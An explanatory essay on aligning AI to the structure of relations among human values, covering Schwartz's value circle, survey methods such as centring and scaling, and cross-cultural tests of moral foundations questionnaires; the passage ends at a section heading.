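# Aligning AI to the relations between human values instead of to one set of values

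## What it means to align an AI to the structure of values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) splits this effort into two parts. The technical part is working out how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is choosing which values or principles to build in. Because people disagree about morality, that choice soon becomes a question of whose values count.

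Simpler targets for alignment have problems. An AI that follows instructions to the letter can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI that infers what people want from how they behave will treat addictive and malicious behavior as evidence of what they want, and will give less to people whose hardships have taught them to want less. An AI that serves only a person's interests has no reason to refuse to steal for them. Gabriel therefore turns to values, meaning what an AI morally ought to do according to an individual or a society, though this leaves open which individual or society.

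In practice, developers often average people's values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) grants that other ways of combining feedback could preserve disagreement, but argues that the usual pipelines, built for scale and consistency, reward one coherent pattern of answers. Work on pluralistic alignment responds to this criticism and aims to design AI that serves people with different values without averaging those values into one target.

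A less familiar proposal is to align an AI to the relations between values: which values support each other, which conflict, and how one community's values correspond to another's. No single author has set out this proposal in full. Its parts come from cross-cultural psychology, machine-learning research on the values models express, and theoretical work on translating between different pictures of the world. Most of the people who developed these parts had other aims.

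### Content, priorities and structure

Alignment research often leaves the word "value" undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews such research. The reviewers first assumed that papers on value alignment dealt with human values, but after a first pass they had to add a question to their grading scheme about whether a paper defined human values at all, because so few did. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had annotators use the titles and abstracts of 281 computational linguistics papers to label the behaviour each paper's work was meant to produce. The most common label was "underspecified".

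Psychology has a more precise vocabulary. A value is a broad goal, such as security or freedom, that guides a person's choices across many situations. Dönmez and Falenska distinguish it from a norm, which governs conduct in a particular role or setting (e.g. disclosing one's sources), and from a moral judgment (e.g. "lying is wrong"). Value content is which values a person or group holds and what each one requires. Value priorities are their order of importance. Value structure is the pattern of support and conflict among values, which researchers usually measure by checking how the importance people give one value correlates with the importance they give another. A moral system is the full set of values, priorities and rules of a person, community or tradition.

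The account of value structure that alignment researchers use most comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. They fall into four groups, or poles. Conservation (security, conformity, tradition) emphasises order, self-restriction and resistance to change. Its opposite, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation), emphasises independence and readiness for new things. Self-enhancement (power, achievement) means pursuing one's own interests and success relative to others. Its opposite, self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), means concern for other people's welfare. Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz adds that people can pursue opposed values, and do, but through different acts and at different times. The European Social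 Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which might promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

### Four things that moral systems might share

The simplest common ground is a shared list of values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that people in almost all of the 63 nations studied recognised the same ten values. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, but these fit within the existing ten.

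Moral systems might also share priorities. In the samples that Schwartz and Bardi compared, benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest and power lowest. In 83% of the samples, the order of values correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average across nations (1 would be perfect agreement). But Black African teachers and students, and students in Fiji and the Philippines, put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Groups whose average priorities are similar can also differ on particular values. The average priorities of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed reliably on eight of the ten values.

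The third candidate for alignment is the relations between values. Schwartz and Bardi hold that people and groups may weigh values very differently while sharing one pattern of which values conflict and which are compatible, and Dönmez and Falenska find the same view in the wider social science literature. The 2001 data support this view less fully in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, where the two main oppositions appeared but several of the ten values could not be clearly separated. Fiji, Nigeria and Uganda were also among the five countries where students' priorities differed most from the average. The structure is therefore least well measured in some of the places where evidence that it holds despite different priorities would matter most.

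The last candidate is a structure-preserving mapping, which pairs the values of one system with those of another so that the relations among them stay the same. The two systems need not use the same name for anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) applied an early version of this idea to what should happen to an artificial agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world, a problem unrelated to moral disagreement. He proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one by structure alone, ignoring labels, and then applying the old goal to the translation. In his test, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, which kept the goal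 intact. This result depended on both models using the same actions (left, right) and the same sensor readings (left end, right end, neither), because a corridor otherwise looks the same from either direction.

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, applies mapping more directly to human disagreement. He proposes "alignment maps" that let people who picture a situation differently use each other's pictures without merging them, and a measure of what the translation loses. His slogan is "processability, not agreement". However, the maps connect ways of representing the world, and a map between value systems would be a special case that someone still has to work out.

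### A village and a port

Take two invented communities whose residents rate the four poles from 0 to 10.

| Pole | Village average | Port average | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Conservation | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The village ranks conservation first and openness third, and the port does the reverse. Three villagers rate conservation 9, 8 and 7, and openness 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Three people in the port rate conservation 5, 4 and 3, and openness 7, 8 and 9. In both places, a person who rates conservation one point higher than a neighbor does rates openness one point lower. Real survey answers are much less regular than this.

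Suppose both communities consult the same AI about whether shops should open on the traditional day of rest. If the AI has only the average ranking, it will put self-transcendence first and treat conservation and openness as equals, although neither community does either of these. The scores 7, 6, 6 and 3 also don't show that opening the shops serves openness at the expense of conservation, so the AI may recommend a plan as though it could fully satisfy both.

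An AI that has only the relations between values can point out this tradeoff to both communities. It cannot tell which loss the villagers would mind more, because the relations are the same in both communities. It also lacks the content of the values, such as whether local tradition forbids trade all day or only during worship.

An AI that has to match the two communities' poles without their names also cannot be sure which pole is which. Suppose self-transcendence opposes self-enhancement just as conservation opposes openness. There are 24 ways to pair the village's four poles with the port's. Eight of them keep all the opposites opposite, and only two of those eight pair conservation with conservation. Using the rankings as a clue makes matters worse, because the village ranks conservation first and the port ranks openness first, so the AI would pair conservation with openness. Somebody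 has to supply an anchor, which is a pairing based on evidence other than the relations themselves, such as the testimony of people who have lived in both places.

### The case for relations

The village and the port could agree on which values conflict while disagreeing about which should take priority. The main attraction of a relational target is that groups with different priorities may both accept it, though they could not both accept a single ranking.

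Aligning an AI to the structure of values also lets it take account of what a choice gives up, which matters for training as well as for advice. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) pushed four language models towards or away from particular values and measured the effect on others. The other values also shifted, in patterns that checking only the target value would largely have missed. However, their index of how strongly values moved together ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 across the runs that used prompts, so side effects differed only modestly between those runs.

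Chen and Shen count any such movement as a drawback, but *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) makes use of it. Steering a model towards one value also moves its answers towards the neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and away from the opposing ones, so a few adjustments cover more of a person's profile. Whether this movement is a drawback or a benefit depends on whether the person cares about the neighbouring values. The relations between values can't settle that, because they don't include the person's priorities.

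Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, come closest to making structure itself a target. They argue that two systems can look alike when tested item by item but organise their moral priorities quite differently when they have to make trade-offs. Their "value-structure alignment" covers the order of priorities as well as the relations between values, so it is broader than value structure in Schwartz's sense. They compare models with a human pattern drawn from one sample of 35 people, which they present as a reference, not as universal morality.

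*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly argues that a set of values cannot serve as an alignment target by itself, because it gives no way to decide which value comes first when they conflict. The paper proposes a "moral graph", in which people link two values by judging that one is wiser than the other in a given context. This target is also relational, but each link records which value people judged wiser, while Schwartz's circle records only which values conflict.

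Gabriel notes that the way engineers build AI may limit the values they can put into it. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. A pattern of conflicts between values is not a quantity to maximise, so engineers would first have to turn it into a score, perhaps by measuring how closely a model's pattern matches a human one. A model could then score well while favouring values that its users reject.

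### The case for shared content

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou, 2023) sets out to define a set of fundamental moral values, arguing that an aligned AI has to be aligned with something and that technical methods without moral goals would be a means without an end. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that societies thrive or fail on the merits of their values and that pluralism is dangerous as the main directive. It calls for a minimum standard of competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which no user or culture could negotiate away. Above that minimum, it supports pluralism in language, conventions and legitimate trade-offs.

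Aligning an AI to the relations between values does not answer this objection. A community that persecutes a minority in the name of tradition can show the same opposition between conservation and openness as one that only keeps an old holiday. If an AI should refuse to help the first community, the reason has to come from something other than these relations.

Shared content has its own weakness, because people may agree only on the words. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including privacy and "justice and fairness", but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and to whom they applied. He asks whether such terms are "placeholders" that conceal the disagreement. He thinks human rights have much to recommend them as shared content, but they raise a similar question about which rights to include. Lawfulness, which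 is part of Kazeev and Phan's floor, does too, because laws differ from country to country.

### Fair principles instead of the true theory

Gabriel doubts that anyone can settle the matter by discovering which morality is true. He argues that each of the major Western theories either has implications that seem badly wrong to people in some known case or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, that would not be enough. Gabriel follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people have reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and that evidence and reason alone are unlikely to make them all agree. Building the true theory into a powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who did not accept it, which could lead to domination.

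Gabriel therefore sees the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair. He considers principles that different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, principles that people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, and principles produced by a fair way of adding up views or by voting and public discussion. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which Gabriel later wrote with Geoff Keeling, argues that the right target is whatever principles fair processes produce, because developers owe a justification to the people whom an AI's actions affect.

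On this view, a shared value structure has no authority merely because surveys find it. Gabriel insists that facts about what people do or believe cannot settle what an AI ought to do, and a pattern of conflict among values is such a fact. Knowing the pattern could still help a fair process. The village and the port would find it easier to bargain over the day of rest if they agreed on what would be lost under each option, though they would still have to reach the bargain themselves.

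In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. Using relations between values instead of average preferences in any of these methods would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to decide which side of each conflict the AI should favour.

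## How relations between values are read from survey answers

Schwartz's circle comes from questionnaires in which people rate one value at a time. Researchers don't ask respondents which values conflict, but infer it from how the ratings vary together across many people. Respondents first compare themselves with short portraits. Researchers then adjust for how each person uses the rating scale, correlate the values, and draw a map from the correlations.

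### From ratings to a map

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. This worked less well with adolescents and less educated people, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which avoids the word "values". Its current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person of the respondent's gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three portraits cover each of 19 values. Schwartz arrived at the 19 by splitting six of his original ten values (security, for example, became personal and societal security) and adding humility and "face", which means protecting one's public image.

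*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) explains two choices in the questionnaire's design. Respondents compare the portrait to themselves, not themselves to the portrait, so that they focus on the goal in the portrait instead of their self-image. Four of the six answers express similarity and only two express dissimilarity because people tend to think they ought to find values important.

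Some people rate every value high and others rate every value low. Researchers therefore centre the ratings by subtracting each person's mean rating from each of their ratings. Centred ratings measure how important a value is to someone compared with their other values. Schwartz justifies centring by arguing that trade-offs between values are what influence behaviour and attitudes (quoted in Borg and Bardi, 2016, *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*).

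Take four invented respondents who rate the four poles of the circle. The centred ratings are in parentheses.

| Respondent | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 (+1) | 5 (0) | 4 (−1) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Ben | 4 (−1) | 5 (0) | 6 (+1) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Carla | 3 (0) | 4 (+1) | 3 (0) | 2 (−1) | 3 |
| Dev | 3 (0) | 2 (−1) | 3 (0) | 4 (+1) | 3 |

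The next step is to correlate the columns. After centring, self-transcendence and self-enhancement correlate at −1, because anyone who rates one higher rates the other lower by the same amount. Openness and conservation also correlate at −1. Each of the four neighbouring pairs, such as openness and self-enhancement, correlates at 0.

The formula d = √(2(1−r)) converts a correlation r into a distance. This is the straight-line distance between two columns of ratings after rescaling each column to have a mean of zero and a length of one. Values with a correlation of 1 are 0 apart, uncorrelated values are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and values with a correlation of −1 are 2 apart. In the example, neighbours are therefore about 1.41 apart and opposites are 2 apart. These distances are the side and diagonal of a square, so the four poles can be plotted exactly in two dimensions, with the conflicting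 poles at opposite corners.

Real correlations never fit a flat map exactly, so researchers use multidimensional scaling to approximate them. A program places one point on the map for each value and moves the points until the distances between them match the correlations as closely as possible. A number called Stress measures the remaining mismatch. Value researchers typically use an ordinal version, which only requires that more highly correlated values end up closer together. The map's orientation is arbitrary, so researchers can rotate or flip it, and the names they give its axes are their interpretation.

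### The circle in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch applied this method to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. Researchers in each country recruited their own respondents, mostly as convenience samples. The groups came from every inhabited continent, but only two were African (Ghana and South Africa), and both answered in English. The study therefore adds little about Africa, where most of the unclear cases in Schwartz and Bardi's 2001 data came from.

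Survey answers can show how values relate only if the survey measures each value consistently. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the questions about one value in similar ways. Alpha exceeded 0.70 in every group for the four poles. For 15 of the 19 narrower values, it exceeded the study's lower threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 groups. The exceptions were independence of thought (35 groups), achievement (27), personal security (16) and humility (4). Claims about how humility relates to other values in a particular country therefore rest on weak measurement.

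Schwartz and Cieciuch then pooled the centred correlations, giving each group equal weight, and drew one map. All 19 values appeared around the circle in the predicted order, though two sat slightly off it. Tradition was too far out, and societal security was too close to the centre because it correlated more positively than the theory predicts with universalism, which also involves concern for the wider society.

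The order of values can be perfect in the pooled data and still differ within individual groups. The researchers therefore checked each group with Procrustes analysis, which rotates, reflects and scales one map to fit another as closely as possible. They scored each fit with Tucker's phi, where 1 is a perfect match, scores above 0.90 count as a good match and scores below 0.85 count as a failure. All 49 groups matched well on the horizontal dimension, which separates values with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) from those with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement). Forty groups matched well on the vertical dimension, which separates growth (openness and self-transcendence) from self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement), but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

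Parts of this procedure make a good match easier to get. Procrustes analysis puts each group's map in its most favourable position before scoring it. When the mapping program failed to run from its usual starting arrangement, the researchers started it from points spaced evenly around a circle. The choice of questionnaire also matters. For the ten original values, the average match was 0.953 with the PVQ-RR but only 0.525 in a similar analysis, cited by Schwartz and Cieciuch, of 53 samples of teachers who took the older survey. A better questionnaire should reveal a real pattern more clearly, but Schwartz revised the portraits several times with the theory in mind, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from that.

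Groups in more developed countries matched better on the vertical dimension (the quality of the match had a correlation of 0.48 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy). Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, found something similar in ten surveys covering 104 countries. Opposite poles correlated negatively, as the theory predicts, but neighbouring poles did not always correlate positively. Openness tended to go with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence. Rudnev and colleagues concluded that the opposition between social and personal values dominates in most countries, while the opposition between growth and self-protection is strong only in richer ones. In poorer countries, the circle may be closer to a line with social values at one end and personal values at the other.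 An AI that assumed the full circle there would get the main conflicts right but could misjudge which values tend to go together.

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the raw ratings for measurement invariance. Self-transcendence, openness and conservation showed configural invariance (the same questions belong to the same values) and metric invariance (the questions are equally strongly related to their values) across all 49 groups. Self-enhancement failed both tests at first. After the researchers allowed for two pairs of questions with nearly the same meaning, such as being ambitious and being successful, it passed the configural test and almost passed the metric one. None of the four showed scalar invariance, under which people who hold a value equally strongly give the same ratings.

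Comparing correlations between groups requires metric invariance, so these results favour comparing relations between values over comparing average ratings. However, the researchers tested each pole separately, so the tests show only that the questions measure the values within a pole in much the same way across groups. The evidence that the poles conflict with one another comes from the maps.

### A shared ranking and a shared circle

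In the same data, people in the typical group rated caring for those close to them highest (+0.79 relative to their own mean), followed by being dependable (+0.73) and the two kinds of self-direction (about +0.6). Tradition came third from last (−0.72), and the two kinds of power came last (−1.33 and −1.40). This ranking resembles the one Schwartz and Bardi found 20 years earlier with the older survey.

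The shared ranking and the shared circle are separate findings about what humans have in common, because the ranking comes from the averages of the columns and the circle comes from the correlations between columns. If everyone in the table above rated conservation one point higher, conservation would move from a four-way tie to first place, but the correlations, and therefore the map, would stay the same. If the conservation ratings instead stayed the same but belonged to different people, with Ana giving the 2 and Carla the 5, for example, the average, and therefore the ranking, would stay the same, but the correlations would change.

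The relations between values and the priority people give them are also distinct in real data. Achievement and power are neighbours on the circle, yet they are about 1.4 points apart in the typical ranking, out of a total range of 2.2. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys and found that the circle stayed largely the same across age groups while priorities shifted with age.

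People arguing about alignment should therefore not treat evidence for the ranking of values as evidence for the circle, or vice versa. A developer who wants an AI to put benevolence ahead of power can cite the ranking but not the circle, which could look the same in a population that valued power most.

### How much of the conflict is arithmetic

Centring raises a problem for the claim that opposed values conflict. Subtracting each person's mean rating makes that person's ratings add up to zero, so a high rating on one value has to come with lower ratings on others. Some correlations between values will therefore be negative however people answer.

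The size of this effect is easy to work out when the k centred values all have the same variance, s². Because the ratings add up to zero for everyone, the variance of their sum is also zero. That variance consists of the k separate variances plus a contribution from each pair of values:

0 = ks² + k(k−1)r̄s²

Here r̄ is the average correlation between two different values, and solving for it gives r̄ = −1/(k−1) for k values. That is −0.06 for 19 values, −0.11 for ten and −0.33 for four, so a correlation of −0.33 between two of four poles would be unremarkable. With only two values, the correlation would have to be −1.

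Centring therefore accounts for part of the opposition between values, but it fixes only the average correlation. The circle depends on which pairs of values correlate above that average and which below. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, worked out the correlations that result when the original scores have no such pattern. If the k scores have equal variances and are all uncorrelated or all equally correlated, every pair correlates at exactly −1/(k−1) after centring.

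With four values, this would put every pair at a distance of 1.63. Four points equally far apart form a pyramid with triangular faces, which cannot lie flat, and no value in it is the opposite of any other. The answers of the four respondents in the table have the same average correlation (four pairs at 0 and two at −1 also average −0.33), but they produce a square. The difference comes entirely from their answers. Unequal variances can make centred correlations uneven even if people's answers are otherwise unrelated, but there is no particular reason for this to place 19 values in the order that Schwartz predicted.

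Borg and Bardi made a more direct check by skipping the centring in six samples, ranging from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations in each sample were positive. The circle still appeared, because opposed values correlated less positively than neighbouring ones. The invented respondents' raw ratings show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.67 for neighbouring poles and 0.33 for opposite ones. These correlations give distances of 0.82 and 1.15, which form the same square on a smaller scale.

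Centring made the circles rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, the centred ratings fitted better than the raw ones in every sample. In the European sample, Stress was 0.045 with centred ratings and 0.101 with raw ones. Without that constraint, the raw ratings fitted slightly better.

The negative correlation between tradition and stimulation therefore depends on centring. In raw answers, people who rate tradition highly may well rate stimulation highly too, just less reliably than they rate conformity highly. The two values are opposed in their relative importance, which is what matters when a choice forces a trade-off, as with the shops on the day of rest. An AI would be wrong to conclude that somebody who cares about tradition has no interest in novelty.

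Researchers also disagree about whether the mean that centring removes is worth keeping. If it only reflects a habit of giving high ratings, removing it makes the data cleaner. Borg and Bardi suspect that the mean partly measures how much people are guided by values in general. In the European sample, people with higher mean ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (correlation of 0.22). Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated both possibilities. Centring gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor such as a response habit, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Since either choice can introduce bias, he declined to recommend one in general. Anyone building an alignment target from such data could guard against this bias by computing the relations with and without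 centring and keeping only those that appear in both.

### From many people to one person

A second objection, which matters more for an AI that talks to one person at a time, is that a pattern across a population need not exist in any one person's mind. In a town where older residents care about tradition and younger ones care about excitement, the two values would correlate negatively even if no resident had ever felt torn between them. An AI that warned each resident about a conflict between the two would be mistaking a difference between residents for a conflict within each of them.

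Borg and Bardi used an unfolding model as well as correlations. The model puts people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. It does not assume that the values form a circle. But if they do, a person near security must also be fairly near conformity and far from stimulation, so that person's own ratings must fall and then rise again in order around the circle.

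In earlier work with Schwartz, they fitted this model to centred ratings from five samples, four British or American and one Iranian. The values formed a circle in all five, and the model described most individuals well. With raw ratings, the map needed a third dimension, which mainly reflected how high a person's ratings were overall. The values still formed an almost flat circle.

This is good evidence that most people's priorities are organised roughly as the circle predicts. It is weaker evidence that people experience the opposed values as conflicting, since someone can rate security high and stimulation low without ever having to choose between them. Changes over time come closer to showing a trade-off. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found in four longitudinal studies that when people's values changed, compatible values tended to move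 in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions.

All of this evidence comes from what people report about themselves. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) looked at what people express in conversation. Eighteen participants, most young and all with some university education, uploaded 79 chat logs with friends, relatives and colleagues. The researchers divided the logs into 5,869 conversations. For each conversation, a language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the participant showed each of Schwartz's ten values, or answered that there was no evidence about that value.

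The correlations between values fell steadily with distance around the circle. The right-hand column below applies the distance formula to them.

| Steps apart on the circle | Mean correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 1.48 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.17 | 1.53 |

Koo and colleagues removed differences in overall rating level between participants before calculating these correlations, so the correlations mostly reflect how the same person varies from one conversation to the next. The ten ratings of a conversation did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the arithmetic described above does not explain the negative correlations. The 45 correlations average about +0.04, whereas centring the ratings within each conversation would have lowered the average to around −0.11.

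The order is what the theory predicts, but the pattern is weak. On a circle of ten evenly spaced points, opposites are 3.2 times as far apart as neighbours, but here they are only 1.3 times as far apart. With a correlation of −0.17, one value accounts for about 3% of the variation in its opposite. An AI could therefore infer very little about how much a user cares about security from one conversation in which the user placed a high value on stimulation.

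Some of the pattern may also come from the rater. Koo and colleagues instructed Gemma to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and gave it definitions of all ten values, which it rated in a single response. A model trained on text about the circle might rate conformity low because it has just rated stimulation high. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers did not have other people rate the conversations. They present the circular order as a check on the ratings, not as a new test of the theory. Before showing participants any results, they asked them in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the direction of the system's ratings 71% of the time. This suggests that the ratings carry some information about individual values, but it doesn't test the relations between them.

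In the interviews, one participant compared her security scores in two work relationships. She found that the score in one chat reflected her cautious wording when she asked for permission, while the score in the other reflected her worries about data privacy. Both scores counted as the same value in every correlation, but an AI would have needed to treat them differently to help her.

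## Moral foundations data and tests of a shared structure

Moral Foundations Theory has produced a second large body of survey data on how values relate to one another across cultures. Different researchers collected it with different questions, so finding a shared structure there also would be stronger support than finding it in another of Schwartz's surveys. The data have not shown such a structure so far. People in very different countries seem to recognise similar moral concerns, but how those concerns relate to one another varies.

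### The theory and its first questionnaire

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004. After reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, they picked out five concerns, or foundations, on which they thought cultures build their moralities. Care is about protecting others from suffering, fairness about just treatment, loyalty about standing by one's group, authority about respecting legitimate leaders and traditions, and purity about avoiding contamination of the body or spirit.

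Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, list the criteria for a foundation. People commonly use it to judge the conduct of others, and they react to breaches quickly and with feeling. It is widespread, though not necessarily universal. There is evidence that humans are innately prepared for it, and an evolutionary explanation for it already exists. The theory's founders never claimed that exactly five concerns meet these criteria. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society from which psychologists have drawn most of their participants.)

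The founders also sorted the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they hold groups together. This grouping is the theory's main claim about how the foundations relate. It is much less specific than Schwartz's circle, which puts every value in a fixed order and predicts which ones conflict.

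Jesse Graham and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 questions. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. A shorter version has 20 questions, four for each foundation.

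Researchers who test the "structure" of this questionnaire usually mean its factor structure, which is how the questions group together. If answers to the four loyalty questions rise and fall together, but separately from answers to the authority questions, then loyalty and authority are distinct factors. Value structure is how the factors relate to each other, and two cultures could have the same five factors but connect them differently. Most of the tests below examine factor structure, which bears on whether moral systems share a list of concerns. Only a few also examine how those concerns relate to each other.

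### Why relations need less than averages do

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Its levels follow from a simple model of how a person answers one question:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is how strongly the person holds the underlying concern. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the concern rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading.

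Configural invariance requires only that the same questions measure the same concerns in every group. Metric invariance also requires λ to be the same across groups, and scalar invariance requires both λ and τ to be the same.

Suppose the village and the port from the earlier example both answer a question about chastity, and the port's translation uses a word that sounds old-fashioned. People there give answers one point lower than equally committed villagers do. In the model, the average answer in a group is

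mean(x) = τ + λ × mean(η)

so the village will appear to care more about purity even if it does not. The lower τ has produced the whole difference. Comparing average priorities therefore requires scalar invariance.

The relation between two concerns shows up in how answers to a question about one vary with answers to a question about the other. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the concerns, this covariance is

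cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ × cov(η₁, η₂)

The covariance does not depend on the intercepts, because taking one point off everybody's answer changes the average but not which people answer higher than their neighbours. It does still depend on the loadings. If λ for the chastity question were 1 in the village and 0.5 in the port, its covariance with a loyalty question would be half as large in the port, even if purity and loyalty were equally connected in both places. The correlation would shrink too, because the concern for purity would contribute less to the answers while the errors stayed the same size.

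Unequal loadings also make correlations between foundations harder to compare across countries. If the purity score mostly reflects views on chastity in one country and views on natural medicine in another, its correlation with loyalty describes a different relation in each.

Aligning an AI to the relations between values therefore requires data that meet the metric standard, while aligning it to average priorities requires data that also meet the scalar standard, which surveys meet less often. Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply either standard. However, measuring relations requires more precise individual answers than measuring averages does, because random error in those answers weakens correlations no matter how many people take part, but largely cancels out in an average over many people.

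### Two verdicts on the first questionnaire

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier gave the 20-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to students in 27 countries, mostly in the countries' official languages. They first fitted the five-factor model to nine countries separately. In all nine, at least one estimated correlation between foundations was above 1, which is impossible. This usually means that the answers contain fewer separate factors than the model assumes. Atari and colleagues cite the study among the reasons for revising the questionnaire.

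They then standardised the answers within each of the nine countries, pooled them, and looked for the best-fitting version of the five factors. Only 10 of the 20 questions were most strongly related to the foundation they were meant to measure. The adjusted model ran in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine.

The researchers tested for invariance in the six countries where the study ran. The comparative fit index (CFI), a common measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect fit and should be above about 0.95. The fit was poor even when they required only the same pattern of factors (CFI 0.870), and the CFI fell to 0.819 when they also required equal loadings and to 0.621 when they required equal intercepts as well.

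Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) used the same 20 questions in 30 societies and found more support for a shared structure. The five factors appeared in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, although the questions' loadings differed between the two.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped people. Iurino and Saucier needed the model to work in each country separately, with samples of 139 to 411 students. Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs of countries. A model that fails in a small sample may work in a large one, and pooling can hide the countries where it fails. Pooling can also create correlations that exist in no single country. If countries with high average purity ratings also have high average authority ratings, the two foundations will correlate in the combined data even if they are unrelated within each country. Iurino and Saucier standardised the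 answers within countries to prevent this. Atari and colleagues object to the two blocs because societies differ from the West by degrees.

The 27-country test may also have been too harsh. Iurino and Saucier acknowledge that every student saw the questions in the same order, which could have inflated correlations between adjacent questions, and that the longer questionnaire or larger samples might have worked better. But two other questionnaires did better with the same students. An international collaboration developed one of them, on general beliefs about the world, while American researchers developed the moral foundations questions and others later took them to other countries.

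The two teams also set different standards. Doğruyol and colleagues treated finding the same five factors, the configural level, as success. The loadings differed, so the test at the metric level failed. The two studies disagree about whether the five foundations are universal, but neither supports using this questionnaire to compare how the foundations relate in different cultures.

Other evidence on the first questionnaire is mostly unfavourable. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reviewed nine articles on it and found that it appears to work well in Western societies, but that evidence for its structure elsewhere is limited. According to Atari and colleagues, the fit was well below the usual thresholds even in studies where five factors were favoured over simpler models. The questionnaire failed at all three levels of invariance in a comparison of Iran with the United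 States. In the United Kingdom, researchers suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers.

### A revised questionnaire with six foundations

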